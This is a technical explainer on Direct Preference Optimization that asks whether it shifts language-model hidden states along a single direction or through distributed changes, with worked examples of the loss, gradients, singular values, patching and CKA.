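# What Direct Preference Optimization changes inside a language model: one direction or many distributed changes

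## What DPO trains, and what the two accounts claim

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A human or machine judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

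Researchers disagree about what DPO training does inside the model. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that it pushes the model's internal states along a single direction, roughly the same one for every prompt. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that it makes small adjustments across all the neurons in certain parts of the model, and that these add up. The two accounts are partly about different quantities, and seeing where they conflict requires some technical background.

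### The loss, with one pair worked out

DPO uses two copies of the model. The reference model stays frozen as it was before DPO, while the other copy trains. For each response, take its log-probability under the trained model and subtract its log-probability under the reference model. This log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The loss for one pair is

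loss = −log σ( β × [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of rejected response] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, which makes the rejected one about 7.4 times more likely. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some steps later, the trained model gives the two responses −19 and −23. The log-ratios are now +1 and −5, a difference of 6, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.6) = 0.437.

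The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the two log-probabilities had instead gone to −21 and −25, the log-ratios would be −1 and −7 and the loss would again be 0.437, even though the model would be less likely than before to give the answer that the judge preferred.

The constant β comes from RLHF, where training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Solving this formula for the reward gives β times the response's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response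 to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, which leaves the loss above. In the example, the implied rewards are 0.1 and −0.5, so the implied probability that the judge picks the preferred response is σ(0.6) = 0.646.

With a larger β, the loss on a pair approaches zero after a smaller move away from the reference model. For the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred to reach 0.95, the two responses' log-ratios must differ by about 29 at β = 0.1 but only by about 6 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Anyone comparing DPO studies should check β, since models trained at different values may have moved by very different amounts.

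Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β × σ(implied reward of rejected − implied reward of preferred). This weight shrinks as the preferred response's implied reward rises relative to the rejected one's, from 0.05 at the start to 0.035 in the example, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. The loss depends only on the probabilities of whole responses and has no term for any particular neuron, layer or internal state, so it doesn't specify which of them change.

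### From token to output

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens. At every token position a transformer, the standard architecture, keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. This list at a given layer is the hidden state. It begins as a stored vector for the token, and each layer adds to it:

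hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer reads from and adds to a running sum that interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full arithmetic in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron number i takes the dot product of its input with a vector kᵢ and passes the result through a non-linear function, which gives its activation mᵢ. It then adds mᵢ × vᵢ to the residual stream. The vector vᵢ is the neuron's value vector. It stays the same from prompt to prompt, and only the activation varies. (Llama, Gemma and Mistral use a gated version with a more complicated activation, but the output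 is still a weighted sum of value vectors.)

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The model then takes the dot product of the rescaled state with each token's output embedding, which gives that token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per hidden state. The normalised final state is (2, 1), the output embedding of "Sure" is (1, 0) and that of "Sorry" is (0, 1). The logits are then 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "Sorry", so "Sure" is e ≈ 2.7 times likelier. Adding (0, 2) to the state raises the logit of "Sorry" to 3, which makes it the likelier word. A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds in this way while the model runs. Real experiments usually add it before the normalisation, which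 rescales the hidden state. Doubling every number in the last hidden state therefore changes no logit, and a steering vector that greatly changes the logits when the hidden state is short may barely change them when it is long.

### Directions, ranks, probes and patches

For a given prompt, layer and position, the shift is the hidden state after DPO minus the hidden state before it. The mean shift is the average of these shifts over many prompts, and it is the usual candidate for the single direction. A direction is a vector with its length ignored. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same).

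A prompt's shift can have a high cosine with the mean shift and still have a sizable part in another direction. If the prompt's shift is (3, 4) and the mean shift is (4, 3), their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. That would be very high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. But subtracting the part of the prompt's shift that lies along the mean shift leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is 28% as long as the full shift.

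Singular values describe a whole set of shifts at once. Write the shifts as the columns of a matrix, and singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the total squared length each one accounts for. The square of a singular value is that amount. Effective rank then counts how many directions it takes to reach a chosen share τ of the total. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, define it as the smallest r for which

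(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

where the σᵢ are now singular values, largest first. They apply it to a matrix fitted to the shifts, though the formula works for any matrix. Three prompts with shifts (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1) give singular values of 5 and 1. The leading direction accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the total, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 95% and 2 at 99%. Meanwhile one prompt in three has moved almost perpendicular to the mean shift, and the measure hardly registers it because the move was small. Signs vanish too: shifts of (5, 0) and (−5, 0) have an effective rank of 1 and a mean shift of zero.

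A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on hidden states. If toxic texts give states such as (2, 1) and (3, 0), and harmless texts give (−2, 1) and (−3, 0), a probe with weight vector (1, 0) separates them perfectly, and that vector serves as the "toxicity direction". Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation, not that the model uses the information. In this example, the probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used the first number.

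Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its output. The experimenter replaces those activations in one run with the ones from another run and checks whether the output changes. Usually both runs use the same model with different prompts. For example, the experimenter could copy an MLP output from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a variant for studying training, in which the two runs use the same prompt but different models. Suppose the original model's outputs score 0.60 for toxicity and the DPO model's score 0.20. If copying fifty neurons' activations from the DPO model into the original lowers the score to 0.50, those neurons reproduce a quarter of the drop. The fractions for different groups of neurons need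 not add up to one, because later components react to the changed activations.

The direction of copying also matters. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) study kinds of fine-tuning other than DPO and patch in both directions. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether a component is sufficient for the new behaviour, and copying from the base model into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on that component. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance if the fine-tuned model has a second route to the same behaviour.

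### Four places to look, and four claims

Training changes the weights. The new weights change the neurons' activations, which change the hidden states, which change the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure any of these, and a pattern found in one does not necessarily appear in the next.

Suppose the activations of 1,000 neurons each rise by 0.01. Each neuron's value vector has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along a shared direction, and the remaining components point in random directions. The shared components add up to a shift of 5, while the rest mostly cancel, leaving about 0.3. Someone counting neurons would correctly report a widely distributed change, and someone looking at hidden states would correctly report a single direction. Conversely, a change confined to one attention head in an early layer can shift the hidden states of different prompts in different directions, because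 all the later layers process the result. Patching an activation doesn't settle where the change came from. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that it finds where information takes effect during a run, not which weights produced it.

The dispute over DPO therefore breaks into at least four claims:

- (a) The shifts are nearly parallel across prompts.
- (b) The part that the shifts share carries the change in behaviour.
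- (c) Few weights, neurons or layers produce the change.
- (d) The rest of the representation stays as it was.

Claim (a) is about hidden states, and it has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, DPO adds the same fixed multiple of one vector for every prompt. In the loose version, the multiple varies with the prompt. Raina and colleagues use the strict version in some places and the loose one in others. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that a fixed vector cannot represent arbitrary behaviour that depends on context. With a varying multiple, the hidden states could shift a lot for a request for a bomb recipe and hardly at all for a soup recipe, but then whatever sets the multiple is also part of what DPO taught the model, and the vector does not contain it.

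Claim (b) links hidden states to behaviour, and it can fail while (a) holds. For example, the earlier shift (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with the mean shift. If the output embeddings of two tokens differ by (−0.6, 0.8), this shift changes the gap between their logits by 1.4, ignoring normalisation. All of that change comes from the small part of the shift that is perpendicular to the mean shift. A high cosine therefore cannot establish (b). Establishing it requires an intervention, such as an interpolation test, which adds growing multiples of the direction to the original model's hidden states, or an inversion test, which subtracts the direction from the DPO model's hidden states.

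Claim (c) covers several separate claims, since a change could be confined to a few layers and still involve every neuron in them. Claim (d) is the hardest to establish because it covers everything else. Parallel shifts at the last layer on the tested prompts are weak evidence about earlier layers or other kinds of text.

The single-direction account requires (a) and (b). Raina and colleagues' version also requires (d), because they claim that directions perpendicular to the vector remain "largely unchanged". Their wider conclusion, that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing its beliefs, depends mostly on this claim. On (c), they claim only that the change is typically in the last few layers, and their account doesn't require it to involve few neurons.

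The distributed account can be true only if (c) is false for neurons. Yang and colleagues use it to dispute an earlier explanation in which DPO works by quieting a handful of toxic neurons, not the idea of a shared direction. It is compatible with (a) and (b), as the 1,000 neurons above show, and it doesn't address (d). A stronger version, in which each prompt gets its own combination of changes with little in common between them, would contradict (a), but the neuron-level claim doesn't require that version.

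## The argument from the DPO gradient

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, infer from the gradient of the DPO loss that DPO changes a single direction. They differentiate the loss with respect to the model's final hidden state and find that the gradient lies along the difference between two output embeddings. This result is correct for a comparison between two tokens, but extending it to one direction for all prompts takes several more steps that don't follow from the algebra.

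### The derivation for one token

Take a prompt x whose preferred and rejected responses are single tokens. Let h be the final hidden state after normalisation and e(y) the output embedding of token y. The logit of y is h · e(y), so the softmax gives

π(y | x) = exp(h · e(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(h · e(z)) over every token z in the vocabulary.

Taking logarithms,

log π(y | x) = h · e(y) − log Z.

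The normaliser Z depends on h and on the whole vocabulary, but it is the same whichever token y is. Both tokens compete for the same position after the same prompt, so log Z drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

log π(preferred | x) − log π(rejected | x) = h · e(preferred) − h · e(rejected) = h · v

Here v = e(preferred) − e(rejected), which Raina and colleagues call the preference vector. (It has nothing to do with the value vectors of neurons.) Write c for the same gap in the reference model, which stays constant during training. The loss on this pair is then −log σ(β(h · v − c)), and the chain rule gives

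gradient with respect to h = −β × σ(−β(h · v − c)) × v.

The coefficient of v is a negative number. Its size varies with the prompt, but the gradient always points along −v, so a descent step on h would go along +v.

In the earlier toy model, h was (2, 1), "Sure" was (1, 0) and "Sorry" was (0, 1). If the judge prefers "Sorry", v is (−1, 1) and h · v is −1. At the start of training, c is also −1. With β = 1, the value Raina and colleagues used, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). A small step against it moves h to (1.9, 1.1) and raises the gap, h · v, from −1 to −0.8.

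Raina and colleagues accompany the derivation with two empirical checks, but these add little to it. They report that h · v rose across prompts after they trained Llama-2-7B with the output embeddings frozen. Under that setup, the loss on a one-token pair can only fall if h · v rises, however else the hidden state changes. They also computed the gradient on a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients were essentially parallel, but the formula already makes them parallel at every point for a fixed pair.

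### Each pair has its own vector

The vector v belongs to a pair of tokens, and the identity implies no common direction when the pair varies, as *MetaSteer* also notes. Suppose one training pair prefers "Sorry" to "Sure" after a dangerous request, another prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" after a geography question, and a third prefers "Hello" to "Yo" at the start of a business email. Let their preference vectors be

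- (1, 0.1, 0) for the dangerous request,
- (0, 1, 0.1) for the geography question,
- (0.1, 0, 1) for the email.

Any two of these have a cosine of about 0.10, and each has a cosine of 0.63 with their mean, (0.37, 0.37, 0.37). The leading direction accounts for only 40% of the total squared length, and the effective rank at a 95% threshold is 3.

A shared push along the mean would still widen all three gaps, but only 63% as much as an equally long push along the pair's own vector. With 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length, that figure falls to 10%. So a shared direction is possible here, but it would lower the loss inefficiently, and the gradient gives no reason to expect it.

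Preference pairs can also push hidden states in opposite directions. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B personas from a dataset with 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. The model had to answer "Yes" to the first group and "No" to the second. Every preference vector in this task is therefore either e(Yes) − e(No) or its negative. The vectors all lie on one line, but their mean is zero. Pushing every hidden state the same way along that line would not help the model tell the statements apart, so it has to learn which sign each statement requires.

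In that experiment, Im and Li trained only the output embeddings, which the model applies after computing the final hidden state. The loss fell even though the hidden states didn't change, so lowering the DPO loss doesn't require shifting them. In D-STEER's experiments the embeddings are frozen, so DPO can't lower the loss this way.

### After the first differing token

The derivation treats a response as if it had one output embedding. But Raina and colleagues trained on OASST1 and Anthropic HH, two collections of assistant conversations whose responses are usually many tokens long.

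Suppose the preferred response begins "I cannot help" and the rejected one "I can certainly". The first token is the same in both, so its contributions cancel. "Cannot" and "can" both follow "I", so the normaliser Z is the same for both and cancels, and the gradient lies along e(cannot) − e(can). From the next token on, the preceding text differs, so the model computes a separate hidden state and a separate Z for each response, and the Z terms no longer cancel.

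Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, give the gradient at these later positions. If the k-th token of a response is yₖ and the hidden state that predicts it is hₖ, then

gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to hₖ = e(yₖ) − Σ π(z | text so far) × e(z),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In words, this is the output embedding of the actual token minus the average output embedding under the model's own prediction. The DPO gradient multiplies it by a negative number for the preferred response and by the corresponding positive number for the rejected one. At a later position of the preferred response, no rejected token appears in the formula.

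Suppose the model gives "help" a probability of 70%, "assist" 20% and "answer" 10%, with output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their probability-weighted average is (0.6, 0.2). If the preferred response continues with "help", DPO pushes the state along (0.4, −0.2). If it continues with "assist", the push is along (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these two directions is −0.89, so two preferred responses that differ by a synonym push the same state in nearly opposite directions. If the model had already given "help" a probability of 99%, the push for "help" would have been close to zero.

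If two 200-token responses differ from the first token on, one position has a gradient along a preference vector and the other 398 have gradients of this second kind.

### Back into the residual stream

In the derivation, h is the state after the final normalisation, as Im and Li define it. Llama computes h from the state before normalisation, r, by dividing r by its root-mean-square size and then rescaling each number by a learned constant, which can be ignored here. Lengthening r doesn't change h, so the gradient with respect to r has no component along r. To get this gradient from the gradient with respect to h, the chain rule removes the component along r and divides the rest by the root-mean-square size of r.

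If v is (1, 0) and r is (3, 4), removing the part of v along r leaves (0.64, −0.48). If r is (3, −4), it leaves (0.64, 0.48). These two directions have a cosine of only 0.28, even though the token pair is the same. The correction is probably small in a real model with thousands of dimensions. If v and r have a cosine of 0.1, for example, it turns v by about 6 degrees.

The gradient may depend more on the prompt in earlier layers, because to reach layer 20 of 32 it has to pass back through twelve layers whose attention patterns and neuron activations differ from prompt to prompt. Raina and colleagues claim that the gradients point in approximately the same direction "across prompts and layers", but the identity covers only the last hidden state.

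### From a gradient to a shift

The largest gap in the argument is the step from the gradient on the hidden state h to the change in h, because training can change h only by updating the weights that produce it.

Let g be the gradient on h for a training prompt x. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of h(x) with respect to the weights, with one row for each number in h and one column for each weight. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η J(x)ᵀ g. On another prompt x′, the hidden state then changes by approximately

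Δh(x′) = −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. J(x)ᵀ turns the desired movement of one hidden state into a change for each weight, with larger changes for weights that have more influence on that movement. J(x′) turns those weight changes into a movement of the other prompt's hidden state. The effect carries over from x to x′ through weights that influence both hidden states. The product J(x′) J(x)ᵀ is a square matrix, 4,096 by 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it can turn g, stretch it or shrink it to almost nothing. The shift lies along v only if this matrix sends v to a multiple of itself.

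*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for logits and credits it to Ren and Sutherland. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the formula to the DPO loss. In both papers, the empirical neural tangent kernel is the matrix through which training on one input affects the logits for another.

Raina and colleagues' reading would be right for a very small network in which h = Ax and training adjusts the matrix A. The formula then reduces to Δh(x′) = −η (x · x′) g, so each step moves every prompt along that step's v, by an amount that depends on how similar x′ is to the training input x. The same holds in a transformer for the part of the shift that comes directly from the last MLP's output matrix, before normalisation.

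Adding a frozen second layer B gives h = BAx, where B triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The gradient passes back through B to A, and the effect of changing A passes forward through B, so the first number is multiplied by 9 in total. A preference vector of (1, 1) therefore shifts h along (9, 1), and (1, −1) shifts it along (9, −1). Although the preference vectors are perpendicular, the shifts have a cosine of 0.98.

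So the network could produce nearly parallel shifts by amplifying certain directions, even if the preference vectors have nothing in common. Finding such shifts would support the single-direction account as a description of hidden states, but it wouldn't confirm the explanation from the gradient. The example also bears on D-STEER's claim that directions perpendicular to the vector stay largely unchanged, because the shift (9, 1) has a part perpendicular to (1, 1) that is 80% as long as the part along it.

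Raina and colleagues skip this step when they write that each DPO update is proportional to its pair's preference vector. The gradient on h is proportional to that vector, but the change in h generally is not. Their notation hides the difference by using v⋆ for two quantities. They define it as the mean shift when they measure hidden states, but in their conclusion they equate it with a difference of output embeddings. The derivation gives no reason for the two to be equal.

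A training run adds up thousands of such steps, and J changes along the way. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model fine-tunes, so the one-step formula may remain a fair guide. This stability still doesn't make the shift parallel to v. Optimisers such as Adam add another complication because they rescale the step for each weight separately.

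### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Razin and colleagues studied a case in which the hidden state does move along v. In their theory, they treat each hidden state as its own set of trainable numbers, alongside the output embeddings. This removes the J matrices, so a step on a one-token pair moves that prompt's hidden state exactly along v and leaves the hidden states of all other prompts unchanged. The assumption that makes the gradient argument exact therefore also rules out transfer to new prompts through hidden states.

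Even here, moving along v does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable. It raises the preferred token's logit relative to the rejected token's, but it also changes the logit of every other token z by an amount proportional to e(z) · v. Suppose "Yes" has the output embedding (3, 1), "No" has (−1, 1) and "Never" has (−3, 1). If the judge prefers "No" to "Never", v is (2, 0). Moving the hidden state by (1, 0) changes the logits by +3 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" gains 2 on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No", so "No" can still become less probable.

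Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They call it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses become less probable on average even though the loss falls. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt in each of ten runs and varying the prompt between runs. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more probable. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more probable were variants such as lowercase "yes".

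Razin and colleagues also showed that, in this one-token case, the probability of the preferred token falls only if the hidden state h moves. It never falls if h stays fixed and only the output embeddings are trained. This counts against a rival explanation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which attributes the joint fall of preferred and rejected responses to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a rejected response moves probability mainly to tokens that were already likely. Razin and colleagues reply that the upward push on the preferred token cancels out the squeezing effect in the fixed-h setting, where Ren and Sutherland first analysed it.

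For longer responses, their theory predicts more displacement when the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses are similar. They turned this into a score and trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from a dataset called UltraFeedback. The higher a subset's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, and in low-scoring subsets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall. (In the theory, these similarity terms enter through the training of the output embeddings, which D-STEER freezes.)

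The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often by using DPO on pairs of the model's own responses. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the preference vectors for those pairs mostly reflected differences in wording. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

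### Could the preference vectors cluster?

Raina and colleagues anticipate that v differs between pairs, but reply that the vectors may cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so the updates would occupy only a few dimensions. This is plausible for some datasets. If most preferred responses to dangerous requests open with "Sorry" and most rejected ones with "Sure", many vectors will point in similar directions at the first token. But three attributes could need three directions, and the refusal experiment shows that pairs collected for one purpose may have vectors that don't point towards that purpose.

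Im and Li analysed a simpler setting in which several behaviours, or personas, train together. For each persona, they took the mean hidden state of the statements that fit it and subtracted the mean of those that don't. When only the output embeddings are trained, the first DPO update is proportional to the average of these differences. A persona learns faster the larger its difference is and the more closely it agrees with the average. When they trained pairs of personas together, the loss fell faster for the one predicted to learn faster. These differences are between hidden states rather than output embeddings, but they show that how much several behaviours share depends on the data and has to be measured.

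To test the reply, a researcher would compute v at the first differing token of every training pair and the gradient vectors at later positions, then weight them all as the loss does. The mean of these vectors matters as well as their singular values, because in the persona task the singular values indicate a perfect single direction even though the mean is zero. Repeating the calculation on random pairs of equally common tokens would show how much clustering to expect by chance.

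A second test would check the inference from the gradient to the shift by training the model for one step on one pair and measuring how the hidden states of other prompts move. If the gradient argument is right, they should move along that pair's v. If they move in the same direction whichever pair is used, the direction comes from the network.

D-STEER supports its clustering claim by pointing to a steep drop in the singular values of the shifts. That calculation doesn't use the preference vectors. In the two-layer network above, the leading direction accounts for 99% of the squared length of the shifts even though the preference vectors are perpendicular.

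## How hidden states move after DPO

The gradient of the DPO loss doesn't determine how hidden states move, so researchers have to measure the shifts in a trained model. Raina and colleagues found that shifts at the final layer are nearly parallel, but their measurements are also consistent with a sizable component that varies by prompt. Comparisons of other models before and after training suggest that preference training does more than add a constant offset, though few of these comparisons isolate the effect of DPO.

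### The measurements in D-STEER

Raina and colleagues ran held-out prompts through the pretrained Llama-2-7B and the version they had trained with DPO. They measured how the final-layer hidden states shifted between the two models and averaged the shifts. The cosines between the individual shifts and this average peaked between 0.92 and 0.96. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is strong evidence that the shifts were nearly parallel at that layer on those prompts. The shifts also pointed the same way, so they don't cancel as the preference vectors do in the persona task.

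The singular values are consistent with the cosines. For Llama-2-7B and a model the paper calls Mistral-1.3B, the second singular value of the shifts was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the second direction accounted for less than 1% as much of the shifts' squared length as the first. The first direction nearly matched the mean shift.

Raina and colleagues also plotted spectral entropy, which measures how evenly directions share the total squared length. If direction i has share pᵢ, the usual formula is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is zero when one direction has the entire length and log n when n directions have equal shares. In the DPO model, the entropy declined through the layers, with a sharp drop from about layer 22 of 32.

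It isn't clear which matrix this entropy describes. The paper presents it as an analysis of the shifts but then compares the DPO model with the base model, which has no shifts. If the entropy describes the hidden states themselves, some drop in late layers is normal. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effective rank of hidden states collapses near the output both in base models and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In that case, only a difference between the two models' curves could reflect DPO.

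Raina and colleagues don't report a sample size, error bars, or the token position where they read the hidden states. Position matters because chat prompts often end with the same marker, and hidden states at a shared final token may be similar even before training. They also report no cosines for any other kind of fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether parallel shifts are specific to DPO. Because cosines ignore length, the results fit both the strict version of the single-direction claim, with one fixed multiple of the vector, and the loose version.

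They started from a pretrained model, which may have made the shifts more alike. Such a model continues text and has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. DPO on assistant conversations could teach it to do so along with the preferences, and that change would be common to nearly all prompts. *MetaSteer* offers some indirect support. It compares the mean shifts that DPO-trained adapters produce for 150 concepts with steering vectors from a standard contrastive method for the same concepts. Averaged over six models, the two agreed better for broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, than for changes such as how an argument is framed. The comparison averages over prompts first, so poor agreement doesn't mean that the shifts varied between prompts, and a different fixed direction might have fitted them well.

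Raina and colleagues use the symbol v⋆ for the mean shift and, in their conclusion, for the embedding difference. All of D-STEER's cosines concern the mean shift, not the embedding difference. The paper doesn't report a cosine between the mean shift and the training pairs' preference vectors, which would show how closely the two agree.

### What a cosine of 0.95 leaves out

Suppose the prompts fall into 24 equal-sized groups, and DPO shifts every prompt's hidden state by 3 units along a common axis. It also shifts each group's hidden states by 1 unit along one of 12 other axes, with two groups moving in opposite directions along each axis. All 13 axes are perpendicular to each other.

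The movements along the other axes cancel in the average, so the mean shift is 3 units along the common axis. Each prompt's shift has length √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, and its cosine with the mean shift is 3/3.16 = 0.949. The average squared movement per prompt is 9 along the common axis and 1/12 along each of the others, because only two groups in 24 move along any one of them, so the ratio of the second singular value to the first is √((1/12)/9) = 0.096.

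Both figures match what Raina and colleagues report. But a tenth of the shift's squared length differs by group, and that part is 32% as long as the whole shift. The effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 90%, 7 at 95% and 12 at 99%.

The remainder could decide what the model does. Suppose DPO moves hidden states along the first of the 12 axes by +1 for requests for bomb recipes and by −1 for ordinary chemistry questions. If the output embedding of "Sorry" is 2 units further along that axis than that of "Sure", and the two are equal along the common axis, the shift multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by e² ≈ 7.4 for the bomb recipes and divides them by 7.4 for the chemistry questions (ignoring normalisation). The common movement doesn't affect this choice, but it could change something else, such as the politeness of every answer.

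D-STEER's figures imply that the parts of the shifts off the mean direction are spread across many other directions. A cosine of 0.96 leaves 1 − 0.96² = 7.8% of a shift's squared length off the mean direction, and a cosine of 0.92 leaves 15.4%. If the shifts are about equally long and the leading singular direction is the mean direction, a singular-value ratio below 0.1 means that every other direction holds less than 1% as much squared length as the leading one. The remainder must then span at least 9 other directions at a cosine of 0.96, and at least 19 at 0.92. Raina and colleagues write that the shifts have "negligible projection" onto the third and later directions. Each of those projections can be negligible even if together they hold a tenth of the total squared length.

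These numbers don't show that the remainder has any useful structure. It could be noise that varies between prompts without affecting the output. One test is to subtract the mean shift, train a classifier on the remainder and check whether it can distinguish types of request in held-out prompts. The classifier should also outperform one trained on the original model's hidden states, because those already contain information about a request's topic. Even if it does, only intervening on the remainder would show whether it affects behaviour.

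### Why the mean dominates the singular values

D-STEER computes singular values from the shifts without first subtracting their mean. For N prompts, the total squared length splits into two parts:

Σ |shift|² = N × |mean shift|² + Σ |shift − mean shift|²

The square of the first singular value is at least N × |mean shift|², where N is the number of prompts, so the contribution of any offset common to all the prompts grows with N. A large gap between the first and second singular values may therefore mean only that the average shift isn't close to zero.

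Subtracting the mean shift from each shift, called centring, shows how the prompts differ. In the 24-group example, centring leaves 12 equal singular values, so the ratio of the second to the first rises from 0.096 to 1 and the apparent single direction disappears. Researchers should report both the uncentred calculation, which gives the size of the shared movement, and the centred one, which gives the number of dimensions in which prompts depart from it.

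The mean shift can also dominate because the original hidden states already share a large component. Suppose each state has 10 units along a shared axis and 3 units along one of the 12 group axes, positive or negative as before, and training only makes every state 5% longer. Each shift then points along its own hidden state. The cosine with the mean shift is 10/√109 = 0.958 and the singular-value ratio is 0.087, so these shifts meet both of D-STEER's criteria. But the final normalisation removes the extra length, so no logit changes. Raina and colleagues don't say whether they read the final-layer states before or after that normalisation. Reading them afterwards would rule out this explanation.

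The most informative control would be to train the same model on the same responses in other ways. SFT on the preferred responses would show how parallel the shifts are when training doesn't compare responses. DPO with randomly swapped preference labels would keep the loss and the text but remove the preferences. If either gave cosines around 0.95, the parallel shifts would reflect the network or the kind of text more than the judge's preferences. SFT and the original DPO could still each produce parallel shifts in different directions, so the experimenter would also have to compare their mean shifts.

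A smaller problem is using the same prompts to calculate the mean shift and to test agreement with it. Because each shift is part of the mean, even ten perpendicular shifts of equal length each have a cosine of 0.32 with it. With a hundred shifts, the cosine is 0.10. This effect can't account for a cosine of 0.95 unless the sample is tiny, and computing the mean on half of the prompts and the cosines on the other half would remove it.

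The choice of prompts may matter more. Pan and colleagues found a higher effective rank when they trained a model to refuse, so results from general assistant conversations may not carry over to safety training. Parallel shifts also don't imply a simple change in the weights, since a full-rank weight change can produce them when its inputs share a large component.

### Similarity after a constant offset is removed

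Raina and colleagues also claim that the rest of the representation stays largely unchanged. A common test of this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same prompts. For each model, CKA subtracts the average hidden state from every prompt's hidden state, then takes the dot product of every pair of the resulting vectors. This produces one table of numbers per model. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 when they are proportional.

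Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves CKA at exactly 1, because centring removes the shift. Take four prompts with hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Moving all four by (2, 0) keeps CKA at 1. Moving only the first two by (2, 0), perhaps because they are dangerous requests, lowers it to 0.86, even though all the movement is along one axis. A value below 1 therefore counts against the strict version of the single-direction claim, in which every state moves by the same vector, but not against the loose version, in which states can move by different amounts along one axis.

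A CKA of 1 doesn't prove the strict version either. If training rotated all four states by 90 degrees about the origin, each would shift in a different direction, but CKA would still be 1.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report CKA for DPO models in *ATTNDIFF*, where they test ways to identify which model another was derived from. One method, REEF, runs two models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It calculates CKA from the hidden states at the last token and averages it over all layers. The CKA with Llama-2-7B was 0.926 for tulu-2-dpo-7b and 0.950 for llama-2-7b-dpo, both DPO models.

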